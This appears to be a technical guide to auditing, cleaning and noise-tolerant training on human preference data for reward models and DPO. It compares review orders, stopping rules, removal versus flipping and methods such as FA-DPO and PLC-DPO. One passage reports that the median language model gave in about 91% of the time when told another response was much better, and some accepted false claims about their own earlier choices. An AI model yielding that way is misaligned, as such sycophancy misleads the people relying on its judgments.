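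On 2,949 pairs of answers to coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human preference 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this agreement to 67.2% with about 101 human checks. Four standard methods used 590 checks and lowered it to between 59.5% and 63.2%.

This large saving is relative to weak comparison methods. AURA's gain is about 97 pairs, roughly one for each human check. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 36% of pairs, so people who checked 590 random pairs and corrected the wrong ones would fix about 213, a gain of 7.2 points with no further modelling. The result for a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is more impressive. Agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with 279 checks, far more than correcting those pairs alone could have achieved, though separate runs differed by almost 10 points.

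There is little evidence that the choice of pairs caused these gains. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full method gained 3.33 points when it chose pairs by score and 2.80 when it chose them at random. When Zhang and colleagues left the network untrained, choosing at random gained more (2.59 points) than choosing by score (1.17).

### Objective pairs first

Liu and colleagues began with the pairs that were easiest to settle. Language models first labelled each pair by task, whether the preference was objective, and how controversial it was. About three-quarters were objective, and a similar share were low in controversy. In a sample of 500, people agreed with 87% of the objectivity labels and 91% of the controversy labels.

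Annotators started with objective, uncontroversial pairs because in many of the others it was almost impossible to tell which response was better. In some, the user's question was vague and both responses were requests for clarification, worded slightly differently. Objective pairs were also faster to check because a language model could assess in advance, in large batches, whether each response was correct. The annotator then read the response and made the final decision. If an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair.

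This order suits an auditor who wants to correct as many clear errors as possible. If the budget runs out early, though, the contested pairs will go unchecked. Discarding undecidable pairs also removes examples of legitimate disagreement. The researchers didn't compare this order with any other. They later thought it might be better to set priorities using a model's description of how the two responses differ, but this would have cost too much for millions of pairs.

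### Grouping items with the same cause

A reviewer can sometimes settle many items with one decision. Suppose the battle date in the example is one of 60 flagged labels from an annotator who seems to have misread a rule about historical dates. If each label has a 0.70 probability of being wrong, the group should contain about 42 errors. Reading ten of the labels may be enough to identify the misunderstanding, and a reviewer can then check the rest against that one rule. Reviewers can also group items that share a topic, a disputed guideline or nearly identical text.

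Liu and colleagues use embeddings to find groups of similar pairs. When their reward model gets a human-checked pair wrong, they retrieve the eight most similar unchecked pairs. When it gets one right with probability p, they retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. They had language models label the retrieved pairs, but the same rule could select pairs for people to review.

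### A random share

Reviewers should spend some of their time, perhaps a tenth to a fifth, on randomly chosen items. If a detector makes the same mistake as the annotators, it won't flag the item for review, and only a random check can reveal the error.

The random share also gives a fair estimate of the error rate. Suppose reviewers check the 500 highest-ranked labels out of 10,000 and find 150 errors, then check 100 random labels from the other 9,500 and find 4. Dividing all errors by all checks gives 154 / 600, or 26%, which is far too high. The correct estimate is 150 + 0.04 × 9,500 = 530 errors, or 5.3% of all labels, though with only 100 random checks the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 11%. Peters and colleagues warn about this upward bias and leave correcting it to future research, but recording how each item got into the queue is enough to correct it.

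### When to stop

A simple stopping rule compares the cost of a check with the value of a corrected label. If a check costs $1 and correcting an error is worth $10, checking is worthwhile while more than 10% of the labels in the queue are wrong. The full rule has three steps:

1. Review the queue in batches of 100 and count the errors in each.
2. Stop when two batches in a row fall below the break-even rate. With 46, 31, 17, 8 and 6 errors, that is after the fifth batch.
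3. Check a random sample of the unreviewed labels. If too many are wrong, improve the detector or the guidelines and build a new queue.

Waiting for a second batch reduces the risk of being misled by chance. If 12% of the labels are still wrong, a batch of 100 will contain fewer than 10 errors more than 20% of the time, but two batches in a row will do so only about 5% of the time. In the third step, if 300 random labels contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unreviewed labels are wrong.

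AURA stops when at least three of four measures have barely changed for several rounds. The measures are its estimates, the verdicts based on them, the inflow and the number of checked pairs. By then the method has settled, but possibly on wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs raises the reward model's average benchmark score by less than, for example, 0.3 points. That is a sensible limit on spending, but most such benchmarks measure how often the model orders two responses correctly, which can stay almost the same even when many labels are wrong. If 80% of annotators prefer response A and 10% of the labels are swapped at random, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels still favor A. Swapping 30% lowers this to 62%. The reward model should rank A first in all three cases, although A's lead in reward score shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 and then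 0.49.

Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and Wu's experiments show the same pattern at much higher rates. With 30% swapped, the smaller reward model still ordered more than 61% of test pairs correctly, although its average score gap had already halved at about 16%. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

The damage was clear when Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and when half the labels were swapped, they were no better than random. Yet each corrupted model kept giving its picks higher scores as it had more responses to choose from. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

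### Running the review

As with gold labels, the reviewer should not be the original annotator and should not see the old label or the error score. Peters and colleagues also recommend shuffling the selected items, since reviewers who know that the most suspicious labels come first may reject them too readily. The auditor can shuffle each batch and mix in the randomly chosen items so that reviewers can't infer an item's error score from its position.

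Reviewers also need enough time and the right tools. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of having people check pairs, training a reward model on the results of each. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 when they also saw a model's notes on what a good answer needs. It rose by 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code. Each method was tested on a different group of pairs, and the groups themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the gain from the full protocol is clearly larger than the others.

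Suggested labels save time, but reviewers may accept them without reading. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) shows reviewers a model's suggestion but makes them select a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". Tan and colleagues tried the software with eight users, but didn't test whether this step makes reviewers less likely to accept suggestions without reading. It probably helps only a little, because a reviewer can still copy the suggestion. It is safer to reveal the suggestion only after the reviewer has chosen a label.

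If reviewers have to see suggestions before they judge, the auditor can measure the suggestions' influence by hiding them for a random half of the items. If reviewers choose the suggested label 90% of the time when they see it and 75% when they don't, the suggestions are changing about 15% of the verdicts. The auditor can also plant some suggestions known to be wrong to check whether those changes are mistakes.

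### Asking annotators to confirm their own choices

Wu's choice-blindness study suggests that showing annotators their earlier choices and asking whether they still agree catches very few errors. When the page presented a rejected response as their own choice, participants missed the switch in 91% of trials (95% interval 86–94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four switches they were shown.

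Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Only an explicit objection counted as detection, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. In an audit, a wrong label stays in the data if nobody objects to it, even if the annotator noticed the error. If the auditor needs the original annotator's second opinion, it is better to show both responses again in random order, without revealing the earlier choice.

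The study gives another reason to hide existing labels from language models. Wu had fifteen models compare two responses, then falsely told them they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Disagreeing with the models had a much stronger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but added that the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time, though newer models may do so less often.

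## Removing, relabelling or keeping flagged data

By the end of the review, people have confirmed some flags, rejected others and left many unread. The auditor should decide what to do with each item based on what is wrong with it.

| Cause of the trouble | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Misclick or misreading, confirmed by a second reader | Correct the label |
| Clear errors, too many to reread, found by a detector with high tested precision | Flip the labels automatically |
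| Useless prompt, or two equally bad responses | Remove the item |
| Suspicious label that nobody has checked | Give it less weight in training |
| Annotators who want different things | Keep the spread of labels |
| Guidelines that don't settle the question | Rewrite them and relabel the affected items |

The last treatment can uncover many errors at once. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), labels for court cases were often wrong because of confusion over who had filed a motion and whether the court had granted it. The project relabelled all 11,177 cases in one part of the data under a new scheme with five outcomes, including "mixed" and "procedural". This exposed 1,139 false positives and 164 labels that were backwards.

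### Flipping or removing

If a pair has a right answer and its label is wrong with probability q, keeping the label pushes the model towards the right answer with an average strength of 1 − 2q. Flipping the label gives 2q − 1, and removing the pair gives 0. Flipping therefore looks better than removing when q exceeds one half.

But flipping also creates new errors. In Min and colleagues' test, readers reversed 47 of the 100 HH labels most suspicious for length, confirmed 38 and called 15 ties. Flipping all 100 would leave 38 wrong labels instead of 47, and each of the 15 ties would still have an arbitrary winner. Removing all 100 would eliminate the 47 errors and the 15 ties but also discard 38 correct labels, a small loss in a dataset as large as HH.

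A stricter rule makes flipping safer. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flips a label only if three different language models all judge it wrong, and uses this rule to build trusted sets of 256 and 512 pairs.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark of cleaning methods, is the broadest test of these choices. It covers five ways of finding suspicious pairs, each with a version that removes the pairs and a version that flips their labels, plus three methods that only remove pairs. Some methods use the difficulty ratio, which compares how well a language model predicts a response with and without the prompt. Two others ignore the labels and keep 6,000 prompts, one choosing those with the most topic tags and the other those with the most varied tags.

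Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B on the results. They first trained it to imitate the chosen responses, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The table shows the average scores given to the trained models' answers by a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

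| Pairs treated | Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models opposes the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| The same | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six oppose the label | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| The same | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
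| GPT-4o prefers the rejected response | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| The same | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest reward gaps | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| The same | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Smallest difference in difficulty ratio | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| The same | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Chosen response with an extreme difficulty ratio | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
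| Prompts with few tags | Remove | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with repeated tags | Remove | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat leaving the data unchanged in 19 of 32 cases, while flipping did so in only 3 of 20. The best method on all four datasets was to remove pairs where a majority of the reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one.

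To explain this, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were generic or made up, so neither label was worth learning from. The same is true when both responses are harmful. Flipping the labels can't repair such pairs, and it also reverses some correct labels.

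This explains why removal usually beats flipping, but not why a majority vote of six models beat a single judge. Yeh and Li suggest that two equally bad responses split the committee's votes, which makes removal more likely. But the rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models oppose the label. If each model picked at random, that would happen 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge.

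### How far to trust the result

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models opposed cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, although the majority rule removed those same pairs, along with others, and raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models also scored the model trained after the unanimous removal well below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the drop isn't specific to the first scorer. Yeh and Li don't explain it. Three of the four committee methods scored between 3.1 and 3.3 on this dataset, which may point to a problem in training. The fall to 3.18 after flipping is therefore not a reliable measure of how harmful flipping is.

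The comparison also lacks a control that removes pairs at random. The two tag methods kept 6,000 prompts, which for HH is about 4% of the pairs, without using the labels. They still outscored eight of the other eleven methods on HH. Perhaps varied prompts matter more than correct labels, or perhaps one pass over fewer pairs changes the model less. Training on 6,000 random pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

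Small differences between scores are probably due to chance. For two of the detection methods, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best rate, which makes these methods look better than they are. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing pairs by difficulty ratio gave scores of 7.11, 6.32, 6.93 and 6.72 at these rates, with no clear trend. Yeh and Li put the best rate at 20–30%, but in four of the eight series the average score was highest at 10%.

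GPT-4o also compared 200 answers from each model with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. The published "win-tie rate" counts every tie as a success. Two equally good models that tie in 41% of comparisons would get a rate of 0.705, the same as the majority rule's rate on HH. On UltraFeedback, all thirteen methods had a win-tie rate of at least 0.58, although ten produced models with a lower average reward than the model trained on uncleaned data.

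Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring detection, so nobody knows how many of the removed labels were wrong. A committee of reward models may just remove the pairs that another reward model would also flag. One of the two backup scorers comes from the same family as a committee member, and even that scorer ranked the model trained on uncleaned data first on UltraFeedback.

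The strongest evidence for the majority rule is that removing these pairs raised the score in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and the four datasets. With DPO and five different base models, removal raised the score every time on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only half the time on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The rule is therefore worth trying on data like HH, with random removal as a control.

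### How much wrong labels harm training

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of wrong preference labels on summarization and dialogue. They labelled pairs of answers from a small language model using a large reward model, whose judgments they treated as the truth. They then made a chosen share of the labels wrong, trained the small model with DPO, and counted how often its new answers beat its old ones.

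When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and did harm only when half were. Later papers often cite the 30-point loss from ten points of noise without adding that it applies only to data that is already close to random.

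Gao and colleagues also found that filtering did not help against random flips but did help against errors concentrated on close pairs. Their filter measured only how far apart the two responses were, not whether the label agreed with the reward model. Random flips are equally common among close and distant pairs, so dropping close pairs can't reduce their share. The result doesn't apply to filters that look for labels that contradict a model's predictions. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, a filter that removed more than half of the data still improved the trained model, but the strictest filter left too little data to learn from.

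More recent studies mostly find that reward models get worse slowly as label errors increase. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of its training labels were random, and to 53.2% when all of them were. Random labels are often right by chance, so randomizing a quarter of them probably made only about one label in eight wrong.

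Accuracy doesn't fully measure the harm from swapped labels. In Wu's experiment, swapping labels also made the reward model rely more on response length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

Cleaning can also make no measurable difference. In a task outside human feedback, *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) flipped 11,120 suspected labels in the training data, and the model's test AUC went from 0.7941 to 0.7942. The new labels may have been no more accurate than the originals, or the model may already have been robust to the errors. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, they could also have hidden an improvement.

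### Training methods that tolerate noise

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change the training formula. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a flip probability to the loss. If p is the model's probability that the recorded choice is the better response, and ε is the probability that something reversed the label, the probability of the recorded label is

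(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Their method, FA-DPO, minimises the negative logarithm of this instead of the negative logarithm of p. The table shows how strongly one label then influences the model when ε is 0.2.

| Model's view of the recorded choice | p | Push in ordinary DPO | Push with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Strongly disagrees | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

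With a flip probability ε, the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability lose most of their influence on training. At ε = 0.5 a label has no effect, and above 0.5 it trains the model towards the opposite label.

Cao and colleagues' RE-PO instead trains on the recorded choice with weight w, the probability that the label is correct, and on the reversed choice with weight 1 − w. The net push is w − p, which equals the push in FA-DPO if ε is one minus the annotator's reliability. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they get the flip probability. FA-DPO predicts it from the pair, using the responses' lengths, how predictable they are and the model's own reward gap, while RE-PO estimates it for each annotator. If an annotator is right more than half the time, w is never below p, so the push can weaken but not reverse, although Cao and colleagues write that a very low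 weight reverses the training direction.

FA-DPO did much better than ordinary DPO on data with planted label flips, but the flips followed a regular pattern that is easy to undo. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. Xu and colleagues planted the flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO's flip model uses, and a flip model that saw only lengths could predict the planted probabilities with a correlation of 0.94. FA-DPO even did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%). Without planted flips, it improved accuracy by 4.8 points over DPO but didn't improve the win rate of the model's answers.

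RE-PO did well in its own tests too. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of written answers, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral model from 28.5% to 35.5%. Cao and colleagues got this result when they started by assuming that 90% of labels were correct. With the three other starting values they tried, the win rate was only 30.9% to 31.4%. On MultiPref, which records 227 annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

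A later comparison was less favourable. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained six noise-tolerant methods with one fixed recipe each and compared them with ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. RE-PO's answers won 49.2% of the time, so it was no better than DPO. Their own method averaged 60.5%, and the runner-up, rDPO, 55.5%. (rDPO assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset.)

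PLC-DPO treats each pair as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. It trains normally at first, then compares each pair's reward gap with the recent average. A high gap counts as evidence that the label is correct, a low gap as evidence of a flip, and a gap near the average as evidence of a tie. In tests with a small model, the full method averaged 59.0% against DPO. This fell to 57.6% without the tie case, 51.6% without the flip case, and 48.9% without both the initial normal training and the rule that limits corrections to confident cases. Giving uncertain pairs less weight, with no other correction, resulted in 53.4%.

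So reversing labels can help if the method does it gradually and leaves doubtful pairs alone. But the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because they cover only the four benchmarks with the clearest trend. The same small model lost to DPO on two of the others. Most of the tests also used a reward model as the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a larger model's answers instead, the win rate on one benchmark was 61% rather than 77%.

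### When tolerant training can replace cleaning

Noise-tolerant training suits data with scattered errors when nobody has time to reread it, provided the starting model is already good at telling better answers from worse ones. The developer also needs some clean pairs to choose the settings. For example, the method by Pan and colleagues leaves out a fixed share of the labels and works best when that share is close to the true error rate. Their estimates of that rate for five feedback datasets run from 1.4% to 47.8%, so no default value would work for all of them. The developer can estimate the rate from a random sample of gold labels from the audit.

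These methods can't reliably remove a systematic bias in the labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this with simulated data, where the true preference is known. When label flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the best method had an angle error of 0.566, only slightly better than DPO's 0.591. With 40% of labels flipped in this way, no method recovered the true preference. To correct a bias such as annotators favouring long answers, the developer needs trusted pairs or new labels.

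Changing the loss to tolerate noise may also reduce performance more than the noise does. In Yeh and Li's tests, rDPO scored below ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets (4.24 against 6.00 on HH, for example). Removing the pairs that most reward models ranked opposite to their labels raised rDPO's score on every dataset, but the score stayed below that of ordinary DPO without cleaning. Developers can combine cleaning with noise-tolerant training, but each should outperform ordinary DPO on their own data before they adopt it.

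Test data still needs cleaning, because a loss that tolerates wrong labels doesn't remove them. The weights from such a loss can't replace an audit either. Cho and colleagues warn that a high flip weight in PLC-DPO reflects the model's current estimate and doesn't show that the label is wrong. When 20% of labels were deliberately flipped, using these weights to detect them gave an AUC of only 0.73.

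### What to record

An auditor should never overwrite the original labels. The cleaned version can sit in a separate column, with removed items in a separate file, so that anyone can undo a decision. For each changed or removed item, it helps to record:

- the original label and an anonymous code for its annotator
- the new label, weight or removal, and the person or model that decided on it
- the reason, such as "misclick", "useless prompt" or "guideline changed"
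- the error score and the version of the detector
- whether a person read the item

The underlying ratings and comments are worth keeping too. People could work out the effect of UltraFeedback's scoring bug by recalculating the preferences from corrected ratings, which would have been impossible with only "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

The record should give the reason for each removal because later users may disagree with it. Someone training a model for poetry may want the close pairs that another developer removed as noise. The record should also show whose labels were removed, since Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. Suppose an audit removes 500 of 10,000 labels, and 150 of the 500 come from older annotators, who supplied 1,000 labels. The audit removed 5% of all labels, but 15% of the older annotators' labels and 3.9% of everyone else's. The same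 comparison by language, topic and label can show other patterns, such as an audit that removed mostly refusals. A large difference doesn't prove that the removals were wrong, but someone should reread a sample from the affected group before the cleaned data is used.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* gives a good example of such a record. The researchers read 60 cases and found that a model had invented facts for court forms that contained none. They dropped 2,639 of 52,841 rows (5.0%), reported that 94% of the dropped rows had the positive label, and published results from before and after the removal. The simplest model had been using the invented facts as a shortcut, and its accuracy measure fell from 0.740 to 0.719, while the strongest model's fell only from 0.784 to 0.782.

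A before-and-after comparison is only fair if the test data stays the same. If the auditor removes difficult pairs from the test set as well, accuracy will rise even if the model hasn't improved. It is best to report results on both the original test labels and a test set that people have relabelled blind.
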